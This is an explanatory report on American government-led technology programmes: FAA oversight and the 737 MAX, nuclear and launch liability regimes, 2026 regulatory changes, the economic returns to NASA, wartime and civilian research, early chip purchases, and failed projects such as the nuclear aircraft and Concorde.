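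A 1958 law created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and gave it a duty to promote civil aviation. That duty became an embarrassment after a fire in the hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida on 11 May 1996, killing 110 people. Federal officials at first defended the airline as safe, then grounded it within six weeks. In October Congress removed the language about promotion and made safety the FAA's highest priority, though the law still directs the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

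The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's own employees certify that parts meet the rules. For decades it appointed these employees individually and dealt with them directly. Under a system it adopted in 2005, it can authorise a whole company, which then chooses and manages the employees. Boeing received this authority in 2009. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to work under this authority, supervised by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff.

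### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient version of the Airbus A320. It wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the new model without simulator training, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots did need the training.

The MAX had larger engines, which sat further forward and higher than the old ones. When the nose was already high, they tended to push it higher. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. In the first design, MCAS acted only if two different kinds of sensor indicated a problem, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail has less effect. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the need for one of the two sensor signals. A single faulty sensor could now trigger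 MCAS, which could act again each time the pilots corrected it.

FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing met this requirement by assuming that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within a few seconds, which allowed it to rate the failure as less than catastrophic. The FAA at first kept more of the MAX's certification plans for itself, but passed most of them to Boeing as the project went on. In March 2016 Boeing asked to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA's training specialists agreed, without knowing how much more powerful the software had become.

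The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The FAA then estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. It reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway tail and let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had, and kept it grounded until November 2020.

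Delegation was part of the problem. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees doing the delegated work reported undue pressure. But an FAA engineer would also have depended on Boeing for information about MCAS, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about it. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year to do all the checks itself. The wider safety record also counts in favour of delegation. From February 2009 until January 2025, no scheduled American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

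The dual mandate explains this case less well, because Congress had put safety first more than 20 years earlier. The FAA's weakness resembled NASA's in the worst parts of Apollo, when officials had to judge a product that a large contractor knew much better than they did. A law of December 2020 addressed this weakness more directly by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it. The FAA also may not delegate the approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue some of the final certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, a task the FAA had taken back in 2019.

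### Launches, and passengers who fly at their own risk

President Reagan made the Department of Transportation responsible for commercial launches in 1983, and Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act in 1984, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*. The department's launch office moved into the FAA in 1995. Other agencies oversee other parts of the business, as the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains.

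The law requires the launch office to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches while protecting the public. The 1996 reform did not change this, so the FAA has a stronger duty to promote rockets than airliners. One defence is that the launch industry was tiny when it began and needed a government office that understood it. The same was true of nuclear power in 1954, and this defence applies less to launch companies each year.

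The office protects people on the ground much more than people on board. Since 2004 Congress has barred the FAA from writing most rules for passenger safety, except in response to a death, a serious injury or a close call. Companies must tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. The restriction, which supporters call a "learning period", was meant to last eight years, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2027. SpaceNews reported in 2024 that the extension was a priority for the industry.

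The argument for waiting is that few people have flown, and on many different vehicles, so detailed rules might fix a poor design in place. That argument has become harder to defend for SpaceX's Dragon, which has carried astronauts since 2020. When a Dragon carries NASA's astronauts, it must meet the safety requirements NASA sets as a customer. FAA rules give private passengers on the same kind of capsule no equivalent protection.

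### Who would pay for a reactor accident?

In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers together would cover only $60 million. Manufacturers demanded protection, and Senator Clinton Anderson used their demand as leverage. According to Holl and colleagues, he warned the Commission's chairman in March that the bill to protect manufacturers would not move until the administration cooperated with Congress on nuclear legislation. The bill became law on 2 September as the Price–Anderson Act.

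Reactor owners had to buy all the insurance that private companies offered. The federal government would pay up to $500 million more, and nobody would be liable for damage above the combined $560 million. The protection covered suppliers as well as owners.

Congress changed the middle layer in 1975. The owners of all large reactors now promise to share the cost of an accident at any one of them, and by 1982 these promises had replaced the state's $500 million. Today each site carries $500 million of insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owner of each of about 95 reactors must pay up to $166 million, spread over several years. The total available, in billions of dollars, is therefore about

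0.5 + 95 × 0.166 ≈ 16.3.

Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer of coverage. The arrangement gives every owner a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

The remaining subsidy is the cap. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Suppose an American accident did $150 billion of damage. Victims or taxpayers would bear about $134 billion of it, unless Congress later made the industry pay more. If *p* is the chance of such an accident at one reactor in one year, the expected value of the cap to its owner is

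subsidy per reactor per year = *p* × $134 billion.

This is $134,000 if the chance of an accident is one in a million, and $13.4 million if it is one in 10,000. The figure depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure directly, because such accidents are so rare. A three-year federal study led by Norman Rasmussen, published in final form in 1975, used a method from the aerospace industry to trace how component failures might combine. It concluded that the risk was small compared with others in modern life. Critics doubted that engineers could list every way a reactor could fail.

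Economists have tried to avoid this problem by working from insurance premiums. Insurers price only the first few hundred million dollars of damage, so economists must extrapolate to losses hundreds of times larger, and a small change in method greatly changes the result. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and reduced the $22 million to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008. Gillespie and colleagues call the subsidy's value "highly uncertain" but say its total up to 2005 could be as large as the $12.7 billion that the Commission spent on civilian reactor research. That would be about $4 million for each of the roughly 3,000 reactor-years of operation by then.

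Even a correct figure would overstate what the owners gain from the liability cap. Without the cap, a utility facing $150 billion of claims would, like any company, go bankrupt long before it had paid them all, so victims would still bear part of the loss. In return for the cap, the law lets victims of a serious accident claim compensation without proving that anyone was negligent.

### Indemnity for rocket launches

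Congress gave launch companies a similar promise in 1988. A company must insure itself against damage to outsiders up to the maximum probable loss, which the FAA sets for each launch at no more than $500 million. Above that, the federal government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today. According to *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, the relevant section of federal law, the government pays only if Congress provides the money. The President would have 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan.

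| | Reactors | Rocket launches |
|---|---|---|
| Company's insurance | $500 million per site | Maximum probable loss, up to $500 million |
| Next layer | All reactor owners, up to about $16 billion | The state, up to about $4 billion, if Congress agrees |
| Damage above that | No company is liable | The launch company is liable again |
| Closing date for new cover | End of 2065 | 30 September 2028 |

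The main differences are in the second and third rows of the table. Reactor owners pay for one another's accidents, whereas taxpayers would pay for a launch company's. But a launch company's liability has no final cap. Even without an indemnity, the state would face some claims, because a 1972 United Nations convention makes a country liable for damage that its launches cause on the ground abroad.

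An official of the Aerospace Industries Association told Satellite News that the launch industry "would probably wither" without some sharing of risk, but also that no American commercial launch had ever failed catastrophically (*Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years*, 2004). That record should make insurance cheaper, which weakens the case for a subsidy, although insurers may still refuse to cover the largest losses. Companies that want to launch nuclear power sources have a harder problem, because the risks they must find a way to cover include possible radioactive contamination (Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems*, 2025).

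### Nuclear rules in 2026

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale and issue the final versions within 18 months (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). In March 2026 officials said they would meet the 23 November deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September the chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The NRC wants to approve new plants within 18 months instead of several years.

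In March the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a new licensing framework for reactors, which American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* calls the first comprehensive overhaul since 1989. The think tank blames the old process for the start-up of only two reactors in nearly 40 years, though high costs and weak demand would also explain much of that. NRC officials expect the framework to cut the cost of an application by up to half, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

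Two further changes affect the safeguards that Congress created after the Fermi 1 dispute. In October the NRC set schedules for contested hearings, about a year for most and six months for the simplest, and hearings will now begin before the staff finish their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November it limited the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to matters that significantly affect safety, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A breeder like Fermi 1 would presumably still qualify for the committee's review, but the tenth copy of an approved design might not. Skipping that review would save time but leave fewer outsiders looking for problems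 that appear only with use.

Other proposals are still open. In July the NRC proposed to drop a principle that has kept radiation exposure to a minimum for 50 years, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). In September it proposed to rewrite many of the licensing and oversight rules for both existing and new plants, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

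The orders have also reopened the argument about the NRC's independence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September that the orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because it must submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh told Murphy that the NRC still makes its own decisions and will not approve anything unsafe. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, which gives the others a reason to be careful about disagreeing with him.

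The Energy Department's pilot programme goes further towards the old arrangement, because the department both promotes the test reactors and authorises them. The October rule that lets the NRC draw on this work still requires applicants to identify any differences in design, site or hazards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). How independent the result is will depend on how thoroughly NRC staff check the department's work.

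### Launch rules in 2026

The FAA is loosening its launch rules under a separate executive order of August 2025. In July 2026 it moved to ease environmental reviews (Pawlyk, 2026, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*). In October it proposed five changes to the licensing process, one of which would combine three safety analyses into a single submission (Department of Transportation, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*).

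Three more proposals followed on 5 November. Two concern flight aborts, in which the operator ends a flight, often by destroying a rocket that has left its planned path. They would define more clearly when an abort is necessary and let operators switch off the abort system during parts of a flight. The third would let operators account for a spacecraft breaking up during descent when they calculate whether an uncontrolled re-entry could injure many people at once. The public can comment until 9 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). The department announced the package under the title *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, and plans a larger overhaul in 2027.

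The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035, or about 27 a day, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. Its present rules limit the risk of each one to an average of 0.0001 casualties among the public. If all 10,000 ran at that limit, the expected number would be

10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 casualty a year.

Most launches fall well below the limit, so the true figure should be lower. But a limit on each flight does not cap the total, which will grow with the industry, and the launch office has a duty to promote that industry.

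## What did the rest of the economy gain?

The wider American economy gained from government-led programmes, but the gains varied greatly. NASA's contracts during the space race made favoured local industries 35% to 50% larger, without making them or their neighbours measurably more productive. Research contracts from the Second World War helped build centres of invention that lasted at least into the 1970s. Estimated returns on federal civilian research since the war are very high, but the evidence on military research is conflicting.

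Every estimate of these gains compares the real economy with the economy as it would have been without the programme, which nobody can observe. NASA chose firms that were already good at the work, so a district full of aircraft companies might have grown quickly even without NASA contracts. A simple comparison with districts that won no contracts would credit NASA with growth it did not cause.

### What NASA's contracts did for local industry

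*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) dealt with this problem by using Soviet space technology to predict where NASA's money would go. Soviet engineers had to solve many of the same problems as NASA's, but had no reason to favour technologies in which American firms were strong.

In a 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley took the scientific terms from CIA assessments of Soviet space technology, written after 1958 and since declassified, and searched for them in American patents from before 1958. An industry in a given county scored high if its patents resembled the later Soviet technology. Such an industry could already make some of what a space programme needs before the United States decided to go to the Moon.

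Kantor and Whalley then compared how high and low scorers grew after 1958. High scorers might have grown faster for reasons that had nothing to do with space, so they made the same comparison in industries that NASA rarely used. (Two industries, transport equipment and electronics, received nearly 90% of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors.) Suppose that space industries grew by 60% where the score was high and 15% where it was low, while other industries grew by 20% and 15%. The estimated effect of the space race would be

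(60 − 15) − (20 − 15) = 40 percentage points.

The draft's data cover 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Counties with high and low scores had followed similar trends before 1958, which makes the comparison more believable.

Employment, capital and value added (the value of a firm's output minus the materials it buys) grew by 35% to 50% in the favoured industries. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties, as Kantor explained in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the paper. The favoured firms hired and produced more but did not get noticeably more output from the same labour and capital. New technologies can take decades to produce gains, so the two economists also looked at later years, but the effects in the late 1980s and early 1990s were not much bigger than those in the 1960s and 1970s.

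They also calculated that each extra dollar of NASA contracts raised output by about 30 cents, a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3. Florida State University, where Kantor works, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. A multiplier below one suggests that NASA's work partly replaced other work, perhaps because contractors hired engineers who already had jobs. Some of the money went to subcontractors in other states, but Kantor and Whalley found that the national effect was about the same as the local one.

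Kantor argues that the Moon programme combined existing ideas and sped up their development, but added little new knowledge. Whalley advises judging such a programme by how much people value the mission itself.

The study covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out the research that NASA paid for at universities and in its own centres, which may have been more basic. Universities accounted for only 1.7% of the people working for NASA in 1965, however. Because the study compares counties, it also cannot detect a benefit that reached all of them equally. If NASA's orders made electronic parts cheaper for every manufacturer, for example, high- and low-scoring counties would both have gained, and the difference between them would not have changed.

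*Space exploration and economic growth* gives a much more favourable estimate for the whole economy, finding that space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised real GDP by an average of 2.2% after 20 years. Such an estimate can include benefits that spread everywhere, but it has no unaffected region for comparison, so it may also include growth that had other causes.

### Research contracts in the Second World War

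Gross and Sampat found more lasting effects from the contracts of Vannevar Bush's wartime research organisation. The contracts were worth more than $9 billion in today's money. At the height of the war, the US government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

They compared clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county. For each cluster they worked out what share of the patents filed between 1941 and 1948 came from government war research, and then compared patenting in every year from 1930 to 1970. Clusters with high and low shares had grown at similar rates before the war. The heavily funded ones surged during the war, fell back when it ended, and then pulled steadily ahead. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no wartime funding.

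Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, is an extreme case. Its communications patents rose almost 30-fold during the war. They fell back almost to their old level afterwards, but by 1965 they were more than ten times the pre-war figure.

Bush's organisation closed after the war, so its own spending cannot explain growth in the 1960s. Gross and Sampat found that patents citing the wartime inventions and patents by the wartime contractors each accounted for little of the growth. Later government money does not explain it either, because the effect was about the same in clusters that received a lot of federal research funding after the war and in those that received little.

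The remaining explanation is that firms and researchers benefit from being near one another. Once a place has many radio engineers, an electronics firm has a reason to open there, and that firm attracts more engineers. Companies moved into the funded clusters from other counties and fields, and new ones started there. Patents also became less concentrated in a single dominant company.

The wartime research also seems to have brought jobs. In 1980, electrical manufacturing industries linked to the research employed roughly 90% more people in counties where it had taken place than in other counties. This evidence is weaker than the patent comparison because Gross and Sampat had no pre-war employment figures to check whether the counties were alike beforehand.

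Invention declined after the war in lightly funded clusters, so some of the growth in heavily funded ones probably came from invention moving there and was not a gain for the country as a whole. The contracts mainly strengthened existing centres, since their effect came entirely from the 5% of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s.

Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones to see whether the country as a whole changed. By 1970, patenting in the most heavily funded technologies had grown over 50% more in the United States than in the other two countries. The war therefore pushed American invention towards fields such as electronics and communications, although this comparison does not show how much it added to invention overall.

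### Why the two results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Kantor and Whalley looked for higher productivity, while Gross and Sampat mostly counted patents. Both found that public money concentrated activity in certain places. They do disagree about who else benefited. Gross and Sampat found smaller gains in related technologies within the same county, while Kantor and Whalley found almost no gains outside the favoured industries.

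The type of research may explain part of this. Many of the technologies in the wartime contracts barely existed before 1940, and university physicists led most of the major programmes. NASA, by contrast, spent most of its money on turning known methods into reliable hardware.

Wartime inventions may also have had wider uses than NASA's. Radar research produced components and skills that were useful in television, telephones and computers, whereas a lunar module was useful only for landing on the Moon. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because NASA also spent heavily on electronics, the field in which the wartime contracts had their largest effect. Timing may explain the difference. Electronics was a young field with little public funding in 1940, but by the 1960s the armed services and private companies were already spending a great deal on it, so NASA's money probably had less effect.

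Most of the wartime secrecy orders ended with the war, so other firms could learn about the inventions while they were still new. If the orders had stayed in place, other firms would seem likely to have gained less from the wartime work than from that of NASA, a civilian agency.

Contractors were also freer to reuse the wartime work because many could keep their patents without requesting a waiver, which NASA's contractors had to do. After 1945 the researchers had to find other uses for their skills because their wartime customer had gone. NASA kept buying from the same places after the Moon landings, so its contractors had less need to look for new markets. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tests them against each other.

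### Public research as a whole

Two programmes cannot show what public research usually achieves. Estimates of the return on all research also help little, because they combine government and private spending, as Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to isolate the government's part. They found 257 large changes in research funding in the federal budgets from 1947 to 2019 for the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They read speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each change. They excluded 46 that responded to short-term economic problems such as recessions, since a recession could affect productivity by itself. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as catching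 up with the Soviet Union or curing cancer. They then tracked American productivity for 15 years after each change.

When Congress increased civilian research funding, productivity did not change significantly for several years and then rose slowly. A 1% increase in the government's stock of research eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%. Some of that gain came from roads, schools and other public works that state and local governments built in the same years. Excluding that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that each extra dollar in the stock of research raises GDP by $1.40 to $2.10 a year, a return of 140% to 210%.

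The government must keep spending to maintain that stock, because research loses about 16% of its value each year as it goes out of date. If future income is discounted at 7% a year, their preferred return of 171% means that each dollar spent is eventually worth

1.71 / (0.07 + 0.16) ≈ 7.4

dollars of GDP. For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office puts the yearly return on roads and other public infrastructure at 12.4%.

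Using the same method, Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity gain from military research within 15 years, though their estimates are so uncertain that the effect could be positive or negative. They suggest the benefits might be smaller or slower to appear because the armed services keep much of their research secret and spend a larger share of their research money than civilian agencies do on developing particular products. At the peak, about 66 cents of each extra military dollar went to development, while 32 cents of each extra civilian dollar went to basic research.

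NASA's part in these results is hard to reconcile with Kantor and Whalley's nearly opposite conclusion. When Fieldhouse and Mertens used only changes in NASA's funding, productivity rose by about as much as before, though later. Benefits that spread across the whole country could explain the difference, since a comparison between counties would miss them. But the national estimate depends heavily on the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the space race began and the Cold War intensified. Without those years, the statistical evidence becomes marginal. The two studies therefore rely on much the same episode.

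Public research may also change how much companies spend on their own research. It could reduce private research by hiring scientists whom companies wanted, or increase it by paying for early discoveries that companies then develop. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, compared countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. They found that defence research increased private research and raised productivity growth, and that some of the benefits reached other countries.

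The American figures from Fieldhouse and Mertens support this only for the first few years. For each extra dollar of military research capital, private research capital was up to 85 cents higher after about five years. It then fell, eventually to as much as 88 cents below what it would otherwise have been. Companies may have brought their research forward to compete for defence contracts instead of permanently doing more. Civilian funding drew in less private research capital, at most about 20 cents per dollar, but did not cause the same reversal.

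### How the government became the first big customer for computer chips

A government can also benefit other firms by buying a product while it is still too expensive for them. The best-known example is the integrated circuit, or computer chip, which puts several electronic components on one piece of silicon. Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented it in 1958 and 1959, largely with their own money. At first a chip cost much more than the separate parts it replaced, so few companies wanted it. But the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II nuclear missile needed small, light guidance computers, and the government was willing to pay for them.

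Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, state that Apollo and Minuteman used more than 95% of all the chips made in 1965. This is probably too high. The economist John Tilton published these figures for American production in 1971:

| Year | Average price of a chip | Share of production, by value, for military and space use |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
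| 1963 | $31.60 | 94% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

Tilton's shares include every military and space programme, so Apollo and Minuteman together cannot have taken more than 72% of production by value in 1965. About 95% fits 1963 much better. The broader point still holds, because the government was almost the only customer for the first two years and the largest until about 1966.

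These orders helped to lower prices because chipmakers got better at making chips as they made more of them. A factory makes many chips at once on a thin slice of silicon, and in the early years most of them did not work. Suppose a slice costs $500 to process and holds 100 chips. If only 10 work, each good chip costs $50. If practice raises the number to 60, each costs $8.33. In this example, fewer failures alone would explain the whole fall in price between 1962 and 1965, though in reality larger factories and competition between manufacturers also helped.

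No computer company had a good reason to pay for that practice, because its rivals could have bought the cheaper chips too. Utilities that might have bought the first reactors of a new design faced the same problem. Military and space programmes paid the high early prices because they needed the chips at once. Cuéllar and colleagues note that by the end of the decade, chips were cheap enough for a much larger commercial market.

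Most of this benefit would not appear in Kantor and Whalley's results, because a chip whose price fell from $50 to $2.33 was cheaper for buyers in every county, whether or not NASA had spent money there.

The government's chip orders worked well partly because commercial buyers wanted nearly the same product. A missile chip had to survive harsher conditions than an office computer chip, but the factory made both in much the same way. Large orders for bombers had helped airliners for a similar reason, but orders for Moon rockets could not help another industry this way.

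### Was military demand necessary?

In his work on war and economic growth, Ruttan argued that American and world technology would look very different without military research and purchases. The military often paid for performance when a new technology was still too expensive or unreliable for ordinary customers. On this view, companies would have developed aircraft, computers, semiconductors and the internet much later without that support.

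The argument is strongest for nuclear power. It is hard to imagine a company paying for the wartime plants and the Navy's reactors to sell electricity, which it could already make from coal.

The argument is weaker for chips, because private firms had already invented them and demand for computers was growing. Without Apollo and Minuteman, chips might have become cheap a few years later than they did, or ten years later. Price records cannot show which, because they cover only what happened with government purchases.

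Histories of successful technologies also tend to leave out what was given up to develop them. The engineers who designed missile computers would have worked on something else if the military had not hired them, and some of that work might also have produced useful inventions, though nobody can list them. Economists were raising similar doubts during Apollo. Kantor and Whalley recall that in 1966 the economic historian Robert Fogel questioned whether research for a single mission would produce much commercial technology.

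Japanese companies built a large semiconductor industry in the 1960s and 1970s by selling radios, televisions and calculators, with very few military orders. Their success shows that civilian demand can support the industry once the technology exists. But they began with American inventions, so their case leaves open whether civilian buyers would have paid for the first chips, which were expensive.

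Gross and Sampat's comparison with Britain and France supports a more modest version of Ruttan's thesis. Wartime research changed which technologies Americans worked on, and the change lasted for decades. Military funding can therefore determine which fields advance first and where firms locate, even if civilian customers would eventually have paid for the same technology.

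## Why did some state-led programmes fail?

State-led programmes failed in three main ways. Engineers could not make the technology work well enough, or it worked but too few customers would pay for it, or officials kept spending after evidence showed that the project was unlikely to succeed. The third is a separate mistake, because the first two can happen even when the decision to start the project was sensible.

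Anyone who studies only the Manhattan Project and Apollo will draw the wrong lessons from them. If ten programmes had a firm deadline and three succeeded, a historian who studied only those three would find a deadline in each and might recommend one, even though the other seven had failed. The programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft never produced one, although it had much in common with the Manhattan Project, including rival designs, cost-plus contracts and General Electric, which had taken over the Hanford reactors.

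Famous failures are a biased sample too. A project that officials cancel early and cheaply leaves little trace, so probably nobody has written about the best examples of stopping in time.

### The nuclear aircraft

The US Air Force began work on a nuclear aircraft in 1946 because a reactor could keep a bomber in the air far longer than chemical fuel. General Electric developed an engine in which air passed through the reactor, picked up heat and shot out of the back. In Pratt & Whitney's version, liquid metal carried the heat from the reactor to radiators inside a jet engine. The programme had cost about $1.04 billion by the time it ended in March 1961, according to GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*. General Electric had run jet engines on reactor heat in ground tests, but nobody had built a prototype of the aircraft.

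The US nuclear aircraft programme failed partly because the military, its only possible customer, could not say what it wanted. In December 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission asked the military whether a nuclear aircraft would be worth having, and waited more than two years for an answer. The programme then alternated between research and plans for particular bombers. In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw "considerable military potential" in nuclear aircraft but still could not state a requirement for one. At least 14 groups reviewed the work between 1955 and 1960, some after a single day at each contractor's plant.

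The contractors risked very little. Their main contracts were cost-plus, and the two engine companies negotiated fixed fees totalling about $25 million. General Electric also wanted unlimited protection against claims if a reactor fell on an inhabited area. It refused to accept nuclear fuel until the Commission agreed to terms, and this delayed important experiments by about 18 months.

In July 1959 the Pentagon's director of research wrote that the nuclear aircraft programme had spent most of its money on short cuts to an early flight and very little on a better reactor. The programme was still at least four years from an engine that could "just barely fly". The congressional committee on atomic energy instead blamed the delays on indecision and small budgets, and wanted a flight as soon as possible. The Pentagon later admitted the indecision, but an early flight would have produced an aircraft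 with no military use.

President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme two months after taking office. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), he said a first flight would cost at least another $1 billion and called the prospect of a useful aircraft "still very remote". In the same message, he asked for more Polaris and Minuteman missiles, which could do much of a nuclear-powered bomber's job. Supporters said the reactor experiments were close to a breakthrough, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, and Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported "howls of consternation" from manufacturers. The project was probably easier for Kennedy to cancel because he had not started it.

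### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy started a programme to build an American supersonic airliner larger and faster than Concorde. Britain and France were already building Concorde, and Pan American had just taken options on six. The American programme proved harder to stop than to start. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for the proposal, had already found "no economic justification" for it. The finding appears in *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, who sympathised with the project's critics.

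Kennedy told Congress that the government might change or end the supersonic airliner programme if technical problems remained unsolved, the economics were poor, or the public would not accept the sonic booms. A sonic boom is the shock wave that reaches the ground when an aircraft flies faster than sound. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) tested public tolerance by producing eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for five months. At the end, 27% of the residents polled did not think they could learn to live with them.

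At the end of 1966 the FAA chose Boeing over Lockheed to build the supersonic airliner, on the basis of paper designs, full-size mock-ups and engine tests. According to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, many in the industry wanted both companies to build and fly prototypes first, but officials thought that would cost too much. Boeing's winning design had wings that swung back in flight, but the company later admitted that the machinery was too heavy and changed to a fixed wing. The design weight rose from 350,000 pounds in Kennedy's proposal to 750,000. A heavier aircraft makes a louder sonic boom, and the expected pressure at cruising speed rose from under 1.5 pounds per square foot to 2.

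By early 1969 all three of Kennedy's reasons for stopping applied. President Nixon commissioned two reviews, which were both highly unfavourable, and the one by outside experts recommended ending government support. Nixon kept the reports confidential and continued the programme that September. Congress approved the money easily at first, partly because two senators from Washington, Boeing's home state, controlled spending that other senators wanted. Then the aircraft became an issue in the 1970 elections, and the Senate voted against it by 52 to 41 that December. The programme ended in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion.

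Boeing and General Electric were supposed to share the risk. The government's share of the cost began at 75% and rose to 90%. But GAO explained in 1967 that the government would have to refund the companies' contributions if it cancelled for its own convenience or stopped providing money. The refunds would total about $54 million by mid-1968. The companies could therefore lose their money if they finished an aircraft that nobody bought, but not if Congress ended the funding first. The House committee in charge of the budget refused to set money aside for the refunds, partly because it thought cancellation was unlikely.

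Boeing was more cautious when it had to invest its own money. In the 1990s NASA paid for research on another supersonic airliner, but Boeing declined to invest in the project without a ready market. "It just wasn't clear to us that we could make a salable commercial airplane," its programme manager told the Los Angeles Times (1999).

### Concorde

Concorde first flew in 1969 and carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. The aircraft worked, but it failed as a product because its only airline buyers were British Airways and Air France, which were state-owned at the time and flew seven each.

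Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in a treaty of November 1962. They expected development to cost about £150–170 million, but the cost eventually passed £1 billion. The governments paid nearly all of this, so the manufacturers, the British Aircraft Corporation and the French state company Sud Aviation, had little of their own money at risk.

The most important decision in the Concorde programme was to sign a treaty that allowed neither Britain nor France to withdraw. A new British government wanted to leave in 1964, but its lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages. The terms were meant to stop either partner from abandoning the other, but they also kept Britain in the programme when it had good reason to leave.

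Demand for Concorde was much weaker than it had looked. Airlines took options on more than 70 of the aircraft, but an option only reserved a place in the delivery queue. Pan American and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973. Concorde had only about 100 seats and burned a great deal of fuel, and governments were banning sonic booms over land. One of Nixon's review panels had said in 1969 that Concorde's viability was "very much in doubt". British Airways later made money on its Concorde flights, but only because it did not have to repay the aircraft's development cost.

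### Clinch River and the politics of carrying on

The American economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll offered a general explanation of why governments keep such projects going. In *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983), they argued that politicians have little reason to start a commercial technology project just to bring money to their districts. Once one is under way, though, politicians have reasons to rush the research, build something large, continue after bad news and find new justifications. According to The American Prospect's summary of the argument, cancelling a running project would put people out of work, whereas a proposed project offers only potential jobs.

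If finishing a project would cost another 100 and produce benefits worth 60, the government should stop, whatever it has already spent. But if legislators also count 50 in wages as a benefit to their voters, they see total benefits of 110 and will vote to continue. Most of that 50 is not a gain for the country, because taxpayers fund the wages and many of the workers could do other jobs.

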